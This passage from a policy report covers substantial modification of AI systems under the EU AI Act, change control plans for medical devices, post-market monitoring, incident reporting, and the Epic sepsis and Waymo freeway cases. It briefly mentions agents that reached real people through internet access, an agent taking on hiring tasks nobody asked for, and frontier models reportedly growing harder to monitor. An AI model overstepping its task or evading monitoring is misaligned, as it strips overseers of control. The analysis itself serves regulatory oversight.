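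Using the tool for promotions clearly requires a new assessment because the Act lists promotion as a separate use, so the purpose has changed. The vendor also never trained or tested the tool on performance reviews. The retailer could avoid a new assessment only if the vendor's first one had covered promotions.

Video analysis adds a function and a new kind of data. The retailer should also check whether the feature is legal. The European Commission's overview page lists emotion recognition in workplaces as a banned practice. If the feature scores candidates on how enthusiastic they look, the ban probably applies, and an assessment would not make the feature legal.

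CERRE treats the extension to all jobs as ambiguous because recruitment remains the listed use. But the Act's definition of "intended purpose", reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96*, includes "the specific context and conditions of use" given in the provider's instructions. If those instructions limit the tool to entry-level retail jobs, ranking accountants is a different purpose. This reading is also practical, since the vendor has no evidence that the tool can rank accountants well.

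A sensible vendor expects routine retraining on fresh data of the same kind, but it may still shift the tool's performance slightly from one group of applicants to another. If the vendor planned the retraining and set limits on that shift, no new assessment should be necessary. Otherwise, the need for one depends on the size of the shift. The retailer can find that out only by testing, so somebody has to run the tests even if the law turns out not to require a new assessment.

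Changing the scoring weights can reverse a ranking, even though the vendor built the settings page and must have expected customers to use it. Suppose the tool scores applicants from 0 to 100 on skills and on unbroken employment. Ana gets 80 for skills and 50 for employment because she took time off to care for a parent. Ben gets 70 and 90. With 90% of the weight on skills, Ana scores 77 and Ben 72. With 60% on skills, Ana scores 68 and Ben 78. The retailer has not changed the code or training data, but the tool now disadvantages carers. The vendor should test each setting at its extremes and lock any range it has not tested. Changes within the tested range would then be foreseen.

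Replacing the underlying model is the most important open case because developers release new models so often. In CERRE's example, the swap significantly affects the tool's accuracy, and whether it requires a new assessment depends on whether the first one anticipated such an update. A vendor can anticipate that it will change models one day, but it cannot test a model that does not yet exist. A higher average score is not enough reassurance, because overall accuracy could rise from 80% to 84% while accuracy for the tenth of applicants with career breaks falls from 78% to 66%. If a change of operating system can require a new assessment, replacing the model that ranks applicants surely can. A swap should count as substantial unless the vendor fixed in advance the tests that any new model must pass, including tests for particular groups, and the new model passes them.

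Vendors often test an update in a live trial first. CERRE points out that such a trial could count either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. An applicant whom the new version rejects is affected the same way in either case. If the full update would be a substantial modification, the vendor should at least meet the Act's conditions for real-world testing. The vendor can arguably use that route because the law treats a substantially modified system as a new one that is not yet on the market.

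### Four layers of change

The six cases involve different parts of the system. CERRE proposes sorting changes into four layers:

- **The model.** The developer or vendor fine-tunes it on other data, trains it on new human feedback, makes it accept images as well as text, or distils it (trains a smaller model to imitate it).
- **The surrounding system.** The vendor connects new tools or data sources, rewrites the standing instructions, or adds scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan and act in steps.
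- **The safeguards.** Somebody replaces a filter or moves a safety threshold, for example by switching off the filter that hides applicants' birth dates from the model.
- **The human arrangements.** The organisation changes who oversees the system, who monitors its performance, or who controls it.

Giving a system new tools can matter more than retraining its model, which mostly changes how well the system does its existing job. Suppose the vendor leaves the model alone but gives it a search engine and an email account, so that it looks up each applicant online and sends rejections to those near the bottom of the list. The model's score on the old test data would stay the same, but the tool would now collect information that applicants never submitted and reject people before any recruiter had seen their names. Similarly, the agents in the UK government's July test could reach real people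 only because they had internet access.

A short round of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, and that may be worse than adding any new tool. But a supervisor who tracks only the model will miss changes to the other three layers. For example, when the vendor connects an email account, the model's version number and the amount of computation used to train it stay the same.

The legal definition fits the human layer least well. Suppose the retailer cuts its recruiting team from ten to two. With 2,000 applications a week, the time for each falls from 12 minutes to under two and a half, and the recruiters will mostly follow the tool's list. The vendor's assessment relied on recruiters who could question the rankings, so its conclusion may no longer hold. Yet the definition covers a change "to an AI system", and the retailer has changed only its staffing. The retailer has its own duties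 as a deployer, but the vendor may never hear of the change. The vendor could state in the instructions how much review time its assessment was based on. A retailer that allowed less time would then be using the tool outside its stated conditions of use, which form part of its intended purpose.

### Systems that never had a first assessment

The EU test compares a changed system with the one the provider assessed, so it works poorly when there was no assessment. Suppose a company licenses a general-purpose assistant for all its staff. People in the personnel department start by asking it to summarise CVs. Later, some ask it to compare candidates by skills, experience and degrees, which brings the company close to having a hiring tool without anyone having decided to buy one.

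The Act also applies the high-risk duties, including a conformity assessment, when somebody changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. This clearly covers a company that builds a recruiting tool on top of the assistant to filter and rank applicants, even if it leaves the underlying system unchanged. CERRE finds it much less clear whether the rule covers informal use of the assistant, or university teachers who use one to draft exam questions and model answers but do the marking themselves. A low threshold for what counts as a change of purpose would turn thousands of ordinary employers and universities into providers of high-risk systems.

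Still, companies could reasonably let recruiters use an unassessed assistant to summarize CVs but forbid them to use it to compare candidates. A recruiter who asks for a summary of each CV still has to choose between the candidates, whereas asking which five of forty are strongest produces a ranking. That ranking could be biased in the same way as one from an assessed tool.

Agents make it harder still to decide when a new assessment is needed. CERRE describes an assistant that gains planning and tool use and then, during a larger task, does work the Act lists as high-risk, though nobody asked it to. For example, an employee might tell an agent to "fill the vacancy by Friday", and the agent might start screening applicants. The rule was written for cases where somebody deliberately changes the system's purpose, and here nobody has. Until lawmakers address this gap, the practical answer is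 for companies to block agents from such tasks by default.

### Approving changes in advance: medical devices

Medical device regulators have worked on the same problem for years. A device that reads scans can improve as it gets more data, and a full review of each improvement would delay its release. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer may later make the planned changes without a new submission. Congress wrote this approach into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on it for AI devices two years later.

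A plan has three parts. The first describes each intended change, for example retraining on scans from a new make of scanner. The second is the protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, and test and roll out the update, and what results the update must achieve. The third is an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

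A change that falls outside the plan or departs from the protocol may need a new submission. If an update fails its tests, the manufacturer should not release it under the plan. A change must also keep the device within its intended use, so a manufacturer could not use a plan to turn software that finds lung nodules into software that diagnoses heart disease. Changing the plan itself generally needs the FDA's agreement, because otherwise a manufacturer could relax the limits whenever an update failed to meet them.

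In February 2020, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that guides users taking ultrasound images of the heart. Its manufacturer included an early example of a change control plan for later modifications.

Even a good plan has a gap, as CERRE's hospital example shows. The hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. Before an operation, System A estimates how likely a patient is to die or have serious complications. System B uses that estimate when it advises on anaesthetic doses. System C monitors patients on the ward afterwards and sounds the alarm sooner for those System A rated high-risk. System D uses System C's output to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

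System A's vendor recalibrates it on newer data, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The update follows a plan declared in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But suppose System A used to rate 200 of every 1,000 patients as high-risk and now rates only 120 that way. System C will then use its looser alarm settings for 80 patients who would previously have had the tighter ones. Some of them may never have needed close watching, but nobody has tested System C with the new ratings. System C's vendor has changed nothing and may not know about the update.

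No vendor can test every combination of products that hospitals might buy. A hospital is better placed to test its own combination because it knows which of its systems exchange data. A vendor's plan should therefore require the vendor to tell customers before an update changes the distribution of a product's outputs, and the hospital should rerun its checks on anything that uses those outputs. This costs far less than a new conformity assessment for each system and is more likely to find the problem.

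### Changes to frontier models

The FRONTIER bill in the U.S. House of Representatives uses "substantial modification" differently, to mean a significant change in how a developer deploys a frontier model, one that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The bill gives three examples: letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights, and adding a new feature.

Some changes made after a model's release can make it much more dangerous without any further training, so a threshold based on training compute would miss them. A new feature, for example, might let a model that previously only answered questions operate a computer. Developers cannot recall released weights, so assessing their release is useful only if it happens beforehand.

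The definition is circular, however, because a change is substantial if it makes an assessment necessary, and the developer is trying to find out whether one is necessary. To address this, the bill gives the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days after enactment to set criteria. Large developers would also have to explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to require disclosure. California's law similarly covers "substantially modified" models and leaves each large developer to describe how it identifies them. Two developers could therefore make the same change and disagree about whether it is substantial, though outsiders could compare their reasoning.

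The bill also leaves a gap for internal use, because it defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A developer that gives an unreleased model access to its source code and internal systems has not changed how it deploys the model, so this would not be a substantial modification. The incidents of 2026 showed that such a step can matter more than many public releases. The criteria cannot easily close this gap because the limit is in the statutory definition, but Congress could close it by adding the words "or used internally".

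The bill has a second term, "material modification", for significant changes to the developer's framework rather than to a model. The developer would have to publish a justification within 30 days of such a change. This is useful because a company can also make a model look acceptable by loosening the standard the model has to meet. Requiring the justification before the change took effect would be better still.

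The EU does not apply its substantial modification test to general-purpose models. A developer's own updates fall under the continuing duty to assess and reduce risk. When another company modifies a model, according to CERRE, the test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly. For frontier models this approach is sounder in principle than a list of events, because it also covers changes that nobody thought to list. But it gives outsiders no definite moment to ask for evidence. The two approaches would work well together. The developer would keep its continuing duty, and would also always have to report to the supervisor before making any change on a short list, headed by the release of weights.

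### The incentive to write a broad first assessment

A foreseen change is never a substantial modification, so an EU provider has good reason to foresee as many changes as possible. CERRE calls the scope of the first assessment a strategic choice, because it determines how much reassessment is needed later and who must do it.

Breadth can be reasonable. A vendor that expects its customers to hire both accountants and shop assistants should test the tool on both, preferably before the first sale. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the European Commission advises providers of high-risk systems to anticipate how a system will develop and to address this in their risk management. CERRE also warns that if too many updates count as substantial, providers will stop improving their systems to avoid the paperwork. CERRE's corporate supporters would benefit from a lenient rule, but the concern is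 reasonable because a vendor that finds a bias should not wait until the next yearly assessment to fix it.

Problems arise when a provider foresees changes without testing them. Suppose the vendor writes in its technical file that it "may update models, data and settings to maintain or improve performance." Every change in the table above except the first three would fit that wording. It allows for retraining but gives an authority nothing to check. A more useful version would commit the vendor to retraining each quarter on applications for the same jobs, and to withholding the update if accuracy falls below a stated level for any of the groups it tests.

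If a change counted as foreseen only when the first assessment had tested it, or had set the test it must later pass, vendors would lose most of their incentive to describe foreseen changes broadly. A vendor that wanted freedom to cover all jobs would have to produce evidence for all of them. The rule for learning systems already comes close to this, and the FDA's protocol does much the same for devices.

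The main difference is that FDA staff review a device maker's plan before it takes effect, while nobody outside the hiring vendor has to read its plan. Outside review of the plan would be a good use of limited resources, because one review would cover years of updates. It would also be much easier to arrange than outside review of each update, which would delay even small repairs.

A plan also has to deal with small changes that add up. In the earlier example, the tool shortlisted 22% of suitable older applicants. Suppose the plan permits any update that lowers this rate by no more than half a percentage point. Twelve monthly updates could then lower the rate to 16% without any of them breaching the plan.

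Ordinary testing might not reveal the decline. Suppose the vendor tests each version on a fresh sample of *n* = 2,000 suitable older applicants. If the true rates for two versions are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard error of the difference between the measured rates is

√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*).

For rates of 22% and 21.5% this is about 1.3 points, so the usual 95% margin is about 2.6 points either way. A fall of half a point is too small to detect. But if the vendor compares the twelfth update with the version it originally assessed, the six-point fall will be easy to detect. Running both versions on the same applicants would reduce the error. Plans should therefore require the vendor to compare every update with the assessed version as well as the previous one, and should limit the total change.

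As a backstop, CERRE suggests periodically reassessing whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification, and rightly adds that this has to be weighed against the extra burden. The burden would be modest if the vendor had kept a working copy of the assessed version, since the check would mostly involve running that copy and the current version on the same data. Without the copy, the vendor has only old test scores to compare with, and the old test data may no longer resemble current applicants.

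The rules for older systems create the opposite incentive. These systems lose their exemption from the high-risk rules after a significant design change, which the Act's preamble treats as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. A vendor with an exempt tool therefore has a reason to avoid all large changes, including good ones. If it discovered that the tool ranked disabled applicants unfairly and only a new design could fix the problem, it would lose the exemption by fixing it. Under the Blue Guide's second criterion, only changes that bring a new hazard or a greater risk would count, so a vendor could fix a bias and keep the exemption. But the Act's definition does not include that criterion, and vendors cannot safely rely on it.

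### The missing guidelines

Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification but sets no deadline for them. The 2026 amendments did set a deadline, 1 August 2027, for separate guidelines on how the Act fits with product law. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a Commission notice, lists substantial modification among the topics of planned guidance, but by early December 2026 the Commission had apparently published neither a draft nor a final version. The latest guidance on high-risk systems in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), dated 24 November, is a draft template for assessing effects on fundamental rights.

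The Commission has already done similar work for the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products and defines substantial modification in nearly the same way. On 27 July 2026 it issued guidance on that law with flowcharts and 67 practical examples, covering substantial modification among other subjects (European Commission, *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). According to CERRE, the criteria in an earlier draft included whether an update opens new routes of attack or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. EU guidance on medical device software also has a flowchart and examples of changes that count as significant and changes that do not.

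The method would transfer well to the AI Act, but the answers would not. An engineer can often tell whether an update opens a new route into a product, but a vendor has no comparable rule for deciding whether a two-point drop in the shortlisting of older applicants is significant. The guidelines will need to include numerical examples, or at least require vendors to set their own thresholds before they see the results.

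Vendors of hiring tools will write their first assessments during 2027, and the changes they list there as foreseen will determine which updates can be made without a new assessment for years afterwards. Guidelines that arrive in 2028 would be too late for the first generation of tools, unless the Commission also told vendors to narrow what they had written.

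## Monitoring systems in use

A hiring tool can get worse even if nobody changes its model, code or settings, because its results also depend on who applies, what recruiters do with the rankings and which other systems supply its data. The rules on updates do not help here because there has been no update, so somebody has to monitor the tool while it is in use.

### How an unchanged system becomes unsafe

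The people a system deals with may change. Suppose applicants in the vendor's old data who wrote good cover letters usually did well in the job, so the tool learned to favour good letters. If most applicants then start writing their letters with a chatbot, a good letter becomes a very weak predictor of job performance, and a capable applicant who writes her own may drop down the list.

People also find new uses for a system. The retailer's managers may begin to set starting pay based on the tool's scores, a use the vendor never tested. With a general-purpose model, the new use may be an attack. Once somebody posts a phrasing that gets past the model's refusals, its safeguards are weaker, even though the developer has changed nothing.

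Connected software may change too. If a job board changes its export format and the dates of past jobs go missing, the tool may treat every applicant from that board as never having worked. The job board's operators have no reason to know that the tool exists.

Drift is a change over time in the data a system receives, or in what that data means, that makes the system's results less reliable. In data drift, the inputs change, as when the retailer opens shops in a region where many applicants have foreign qualifications. In concept drift, the same input comes to mean something different, as with the cover letters. Retraining on fresh examples can help with both, but under concept drift the old examples are misleading, so the vendor may also have to discard them.

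### How an average can hide drift

Suppose a panel of experienced recruiters judges 10,000 applicants in January and another 10,000 in December, without seeing the tool's rankings. The tool is correct about an applicant when its shortlisting decision matches the panel's.

| Age group | Applicants | Correct in January | Correct in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 9,000 | 8,100 (90%) | 8,190 (91%) |
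| 50 and over | 1,000 | 850 (85%) | 760 (76%) |
| All | 10,000 | 8,950 (89.5%) | 8,950 (89.5%) |

Overall accuracy has not changed, but the tool now makes 240 mistakes about older applicants instead of 150. In general, if a group makes up a share *w* of all applicants and its accuracy falls by *d* points, overall accuracy stays the same when accuracy for everyone else rises by *wd*/(1 − *w*) points. The smaller the group, the smaller the rise needed to hide the fall. When *w* is 10% and *d* is 9, a rise of one point is enough.

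No panel will read 10,000 applications, so the vendor would have to use a sample. If the panel reads 500 at random each time, only about 50 will come from older applicants, and the 95% margin of error on the change in accuracy for this group will be about 16 points either way, too wide to detect the nine-point fall. If the panel instead reads 250 applications from each age group, the margin for older applicants shrinks to about 7 points, which is narrow enough to detect the fall. The panel still reads 500 applications, but the vendor has to decide beforehand which groups to look at.

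### From logs to correction

Monitoring starts with logs. For each application, the tool should record its version, the data it received, the score it gave and what the recruiter then did. Without the input data, an investigator could not tell whether a problem came from the job board's missing dates or from a fault in the model.

The vendor then needs to measure the tool's performance. In hiring, the success of the people hired is a misleading measure, because the retailer can't follow those it rejected, and a tool that wrongly rejects good applicants can still have an excellent record. To catch these errors, recruiters have to review a random sample of low-ranked applicants. Other possible signs of a problem are available sooner, such as the share of each group on the shortlist, the number of blank fields, or how often recruiters overrule the tool. These don't prove that the tool is wrong,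 but they can prompt someone to investigate within days.

In medicine, a correct warning can look like a false alarm in the records, because a doctor who acts on it may treat the patient early enough to prevent the illness.

The vendor should also set thresholds for action before it sees the results. Suppose it tracks 20 independent measures each month and investigates whenever one leaves its 95% range. It will then have at least one false alarm in 64% of months (1 − 0.95^20), and staff will soon stop taking alarms seriously. Widening the range from two standard errors to three cuts that to about 5% of months. But with 250 older applicants in each sample, their accuracy would have to fall by almost 11 points to set off the alarm, so the nine-point fall would go undetected again. A sensible vendor would use both thresholds, taking a larger sample when a measure moves beyond two standard errors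 and suspending the affected use when it moves beyond three.

Somebody must then investigate and act. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a chapter from an EU-hosted course on AI systems that process personal data, states that monitoring is useless without a plan for reacting. It describes two ways to retrain. Incremental updates are fast, but the model may lose earlier abilities (catastrophic forgetting). Full retraining costs more but can clear out biases that built up over earlier updates. Either kind of retraining may need a new assessment.

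The chapter also recommends being able to return to a previous version. This helps after a bad update but much less with drift, since the previous version would be used on the same new applicants. The quickest remedy is often to stop using the system for the group or task where it fails and let people do that work until a fix is ready.

Before withdrawing the tool altogether, the vendor should find out which other systems rely on its output, so that none of them keeps running on old scores. It also has to delete personal data it no longer needs, but should first check whether an authority or a rejected applicant still has an open complaint.

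### EU duties on monitoring

From December 2027, the vendor will have to run a post-market monitoring system. Article 72 of the AI Act, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, requires the vendor to collect and analyse data on the tool's performance throughout its lifetime, to judge whether the tool still meets the high-risk requirements. The monitoring must be proportionate to the risks. Where relevant, the vendor must also analyse how the tool interacts with other AI systems, which is useful for hospitals that connect products from several vendors.

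The vendor sets all this out in a monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical file. The Commission had to adopt detailed rules with a template for the plan by February 2026. The 2026 amendments replaced these rules with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duty starts for hiring tools. This is a loss because an authority could compare tools if every vendor had to report the same measures. A vendor that designs its own plan can pick measures on which its tool does well.

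The data for monitoring "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources. The vendor therefore depends on what the retailer is willing to share, and should settle this in the sales contract. The duty also excludes sensitive operational data held by police. Secrecy is understandable in an investigation, but as a result the maker of a face-recognition system may learn least about uses where a mistake can lead to a wrongful arrest.

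Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models that have signed the EU's Code of Practice commit to monitoring their models after release for information that could change their view of whether the risks are acceptable. The Code suggests methods such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find faults, and watching public forums and code repositories for signs of misuse. Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to the model for this purpose, because developers are unlikely to pay for evaluations that could reveal problems with a model that is selling well.

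### Deadlines for reporting serious incidents

Some events are too serious to leave until the next review. The AI Act defines a serious incident as an event where an AI system's malfunction or involvement leads, directly or indirectly, to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. These laws include the ban on discrimination at work, so a biased hiring tool can cause a serious incident without injuring anyone.

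| Event | High-risk systems, under the AI Act | Most advanced models, under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm, or breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

The two-day limit also applies to a widespread infringement, roughly one that harms people in several member states. All these deadlines are outer limits, and the provider of a high-risk system must report as soon as it establishes a likely link between the system and the harm or, for a death, as soon as it suspects a link. It can send an incomplete report first. The provider must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The authority has seven days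 from the report to take appropriate measures.

The deadlines run from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. This works for a death or a power cut but works badly for drift, where there is no single event to notice. A vendor that never compares results across age groups won't become aware of drift that affects only one of them, so the deadline never starts. How well the duty to report covers slow harms therefore depends on the duty to monitor.

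The 72-hour deadline in the FRONTIER bill before the U.S. House of Representatives is shorter than most of these, and a developer would not have to establish a cause before reporting. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it. A late report could cost the developer up to $1 million a day. But the bill covers much less than the AI Act. It applies only to frontier models, and discrimination by a hiring tool, however widespread, would not count as an incident.

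The shorter deadline is right for fast-moving incidents. OpenAI began treating the July intrusion into Hugging Face as a security matter on 5 July. If it knew enough that day for the reporting period to begin, the 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 8 July, the Code's five-day deadline on 10 July, and a 15-day deadline on 20 July, one day before OpenAI publicly named its models. The 12 days between the first and last deadlines could have helped other companies that the models might have attacked. A report written after three days will contain mistakes, but the bill lets developers amend their reports.

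Reports also have to contain the information the authority needs. According to a news report that Uuk summarises, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If that is true, developers will become aware of fewer incidents, and the reporting deadlines will matter less.

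### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure of monitoring in medicine, now several years old, involved a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, an American company, included the model in its hospital record software. The model calculated a score from a patient's records and updated it throughout the stay. Hundreds of hospitals used it, although little independent evidence about its performance had been published.

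*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) used past records from the University of Michigan's hospital to compare the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays.

The Michigan team's main measure was the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the team found 0.63. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case.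 The model flagged just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated in time, the patients for whom a warning would have been most useful.

Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before relying on it. The two sides had also defined sepsis differently, Epic by billing codes and the Michigan team by clinical criteria. These points explain part of the gap, but they also support checking a system locally. A hospital that bought the model based on the reported figure had no way to know that the figure depended on a definition its doctors did not use.

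The study does not show that the model had drifted, because it may have been this weak in Michigan from the start. Better evidence of drift comes from a separate study of 24 American hospitals in the spring of 2020. Wong and colleagues found that daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% as Covid-19 arrived, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The same model was now being used on different kinds of patients. The Michigan hospital switched its alerts off that April.

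In 2022 Epic overhauled the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. A federal rule that took effect in January 2025 required makers of certified record software to tell users how predictive tools had been developed and tested, although the health department later proposed dropping that requirement. The old figures are for a fairly simple statistical model and don't show what medical AI can do today, but they are still a good reason to give customers the means to test what they buy. A university hospital found the weakness because it had the patient records, the statisticians and no stake in the product, and few of Epic's other customers had all three.

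### Waymo and the California freeway restriction

Regulators watch driverless cars much more closely. Waymo needs a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to carry passengers in the state, and the DMV can change the permit at any time. New state rules in 2026 required operators to report more data and gave the DMV more ways to enforce its decisions, according to Sierra Daily News.

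On 18 May 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on freeways. The company paused its freeway rides, and in June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It resumed freeway service later in the year. Then on 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

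On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation on the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a DMV spokesman, who called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering zones where people were working, despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. The order will stay in place until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide, which affected five of its 13 operating areas. Rides on city streets continued. Later that month, Waymo issued recalls because its robotaxis had driven into closed freeway lanes, according to *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026).

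Waymo's safety record looks very good. Over 271.3 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same cities. That is 82% lower, or about 841 fewer crashes. The human figure is adjusted upward because people fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower.

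An outside study broadly agrees. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, examined about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles. It found 68% fewer crashes serious enough for a police report, and 81% fewer injury crashes, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). The results for individual cities, which IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* gives, match much less well:

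| City | Injury crashes, by Waymo's count | Police-reportable crashes, by IIHS's count |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more (small sample) |

San Francisco ranks as Waymo's best city in one column and nearly its worst in the other. The two studies count different crashes over different periods, and Waymo adjusts the human crash rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The overall conclusion is solid, but using either column alone to decide where the cars are safest could easily give the wrong answer.

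Neither study contradicts the DMV. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, so the 82% is weak evidence about the roads that the order covers. Crash statistics also leave out a car that drives through a work zone without touching anything, however close it came to a worker. As with the hiring tool's accuracy in the earlier example, the overall figure was good even though the system did one part of its work badly.

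The DMV's restriction was proportionate. The agency was responding to a specific fault, a failed correction and people on foot in the path of the cars, and it closed only the roads where the fault occurred. Critics could say that the restriction sends passengers back to human drivers, who may well be more dangerous even on freeways. Nobody outside Waymo can settle this without the company's freeway mileage and a fair human comparison, but the DMV did not need to settle it to justify the restriction.

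### What an outsider adds to the company's own monitoring

A company will nearly always have better data about its system than any supervisor. Waymo's cars record everything around them, and the DMV would waste public money by duplicating this. The company can also act faster, and its nationwide pause went further than California could have ordered.

An outsider is most useful for judging whether the company has done enough. In November, Waymo and the DMV knew about the same incidents, but Waymo described them as "largely isolated" while the DMV saw a pattern that earlier corrections had failed to stop. A company that loses revenue every day its cars are off the freeway has a reason to see the incidents as isolated, even if everyone there is honest. Waymo had already wrongly decided once in 2026 that the freeways were safe for its cars again.

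Outsiders can also choose measures that the company would not. The Michigan team used its own definition of sepsis, and IIHS used its own category of crash. A supervisor that receives data from several companies can notice when they all have the same problem, which no single company can see.

The public does part of the monitoring in transport. Any driver can see a car in the wrong lane, and a video of the Interstate 280 incident spread widely before the DMV's order became public. A rejected job applicant, by contrast, sees only an email. The case for giving an outsider regular access to performance data is therefore stronger for hiring tools than for driverless cars, but the law has done much more to provide that access for driverless cars.

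### Obstacles to outside monitoring

Privacy is the hardest obstacle to monitoring. Testing a hiring tool for bias while it is in use requires the same sensitive data about applicants as testing it before sale. To catch a customer who is using a chatbot to plan an attack, the developer must look at conversations, nearly all of them harmless and some very personal. Suppose people hold a billion conversations in a month, 1,000 of them dangerous. A filter that catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag about a million innocent conversations along with 990 dangerous ones. If staff read every flagged conversation, they will invade the privacy of about a thousand innocent conversations for each dangerous one they find.

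Supervisors can avoid much of this by asking for counts instead of records. An authority could have the vendor run an agreed test on its own logs and hand over only the results for each group, while keeping the right to examine a small random sample if the results look odd. For chatbots, the developer can add more automatic filters before anyone reads a conversation, though each filter will also discard some real cases.

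Monitoring is also difficult because no single company holds all the logs. The vendor has the scores, but only the retailer knows whom it hired. The AI Act gives market surveillance authorities full access to a provider's documentation and its training and testing data where their work requires it. They can get source code too, but only if they need it to judge compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. If an authority cannot complete an investigation because it lacks information about the general-purpose model, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. These powers are strong once an authority suspects a problem, but they do not give it a regular flow of data that might raise suspicion.

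Researchers without legal powers are worse off. IIHS could calculate crash rates only for Waymo because it had no mileage data for other driverless operators. It also concluded that the federal monitoring system is inadequate for a large-scale expansion of driverless cars, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026). Requiring every operator to report its mileage by type of road would be cheap and would fill much of this gap.

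Companies also report less than they should, and counts of reports can be worse than no information. Suppose one vendor has 10 serious incidents and detects eight, while another has 30 and detects six. If both report every incident they detect, the second looks safer. A supervisor that punishes vendors for the number of reports they file will encourage them to stop looking for incidents. It should punish concealment much more severely than incidents, and check some logs at random to see what the company missed. It should also take reports from other people. The FRONTIER bill would let any member of the public report a critical safety incident confidentially, but the government would only have to review reports from developers.

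### Open-weight models

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it receives no logs from people who run the model on their own computers, cannot suspend them and does not learn when they remove the safeguards. If it discovers a serious fault, it can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. The Code's suggestion to watch forums and code repositories is about the best a developer can do, though this will find careless users more often than criminals who hide their activity.

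This loss is smaller than it seems for narrow systems. If the hiring vendor builds its tool on an open-weight model, the tool still produces logs, the vendor still has to monitor it, and an authority can still inspect both. The vendor may be better off, because nobody can change or switch off the underlying model without the vendor knowing. An assessor can also run exactly the same version years later, which is often impossible with a model that stays on the developer's machines. When a hospital runs an open model on its own computers, it doesn't have to send patients' records through another company.

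The main gap in monitoring downloadable models is deliberate misuse. A developer that offers a model through an API can notice that a customer keeps probing other companies' networks and close the account, but nobody can do this for a downloaded model. Cloud companies could watch for some kinds of abuse, but only by inspecting their customers' work, and a small enough model can run without the cloud. Supervisors therefore have to monitor the harm instead of the model, for example through reports from organisations that suffer cyberattacks. These reports arrive only after the damage and may not show which model the attacker used, so monitoring downloadable models cannot make up for a weak assessment before release.

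## Dividing duties among developers, modifiers and deployers

As the hiring case showed, the company that finds a fault in an AI system often needs another company to repair it. The EU AI Act gives each party duties that fit its role and requires the parties to inform each other.

Schnurr uses the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what one company knows about its own value chain. The vendor knows whose model it licensed but may not know who supplied the model's data, and the data supplier rarely learns that its data helped build a hiring tool. It is not obvious who should be responsible in such a chain. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, a law journal article, builds on four principles: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. In the hiring case, these point to different companies. The retailer benefits from the tool and controls its use, the vendor is best placed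 to foresee how a ranking can go wrong, and the developer has the most capable engineers.

### How a company becomes the provider

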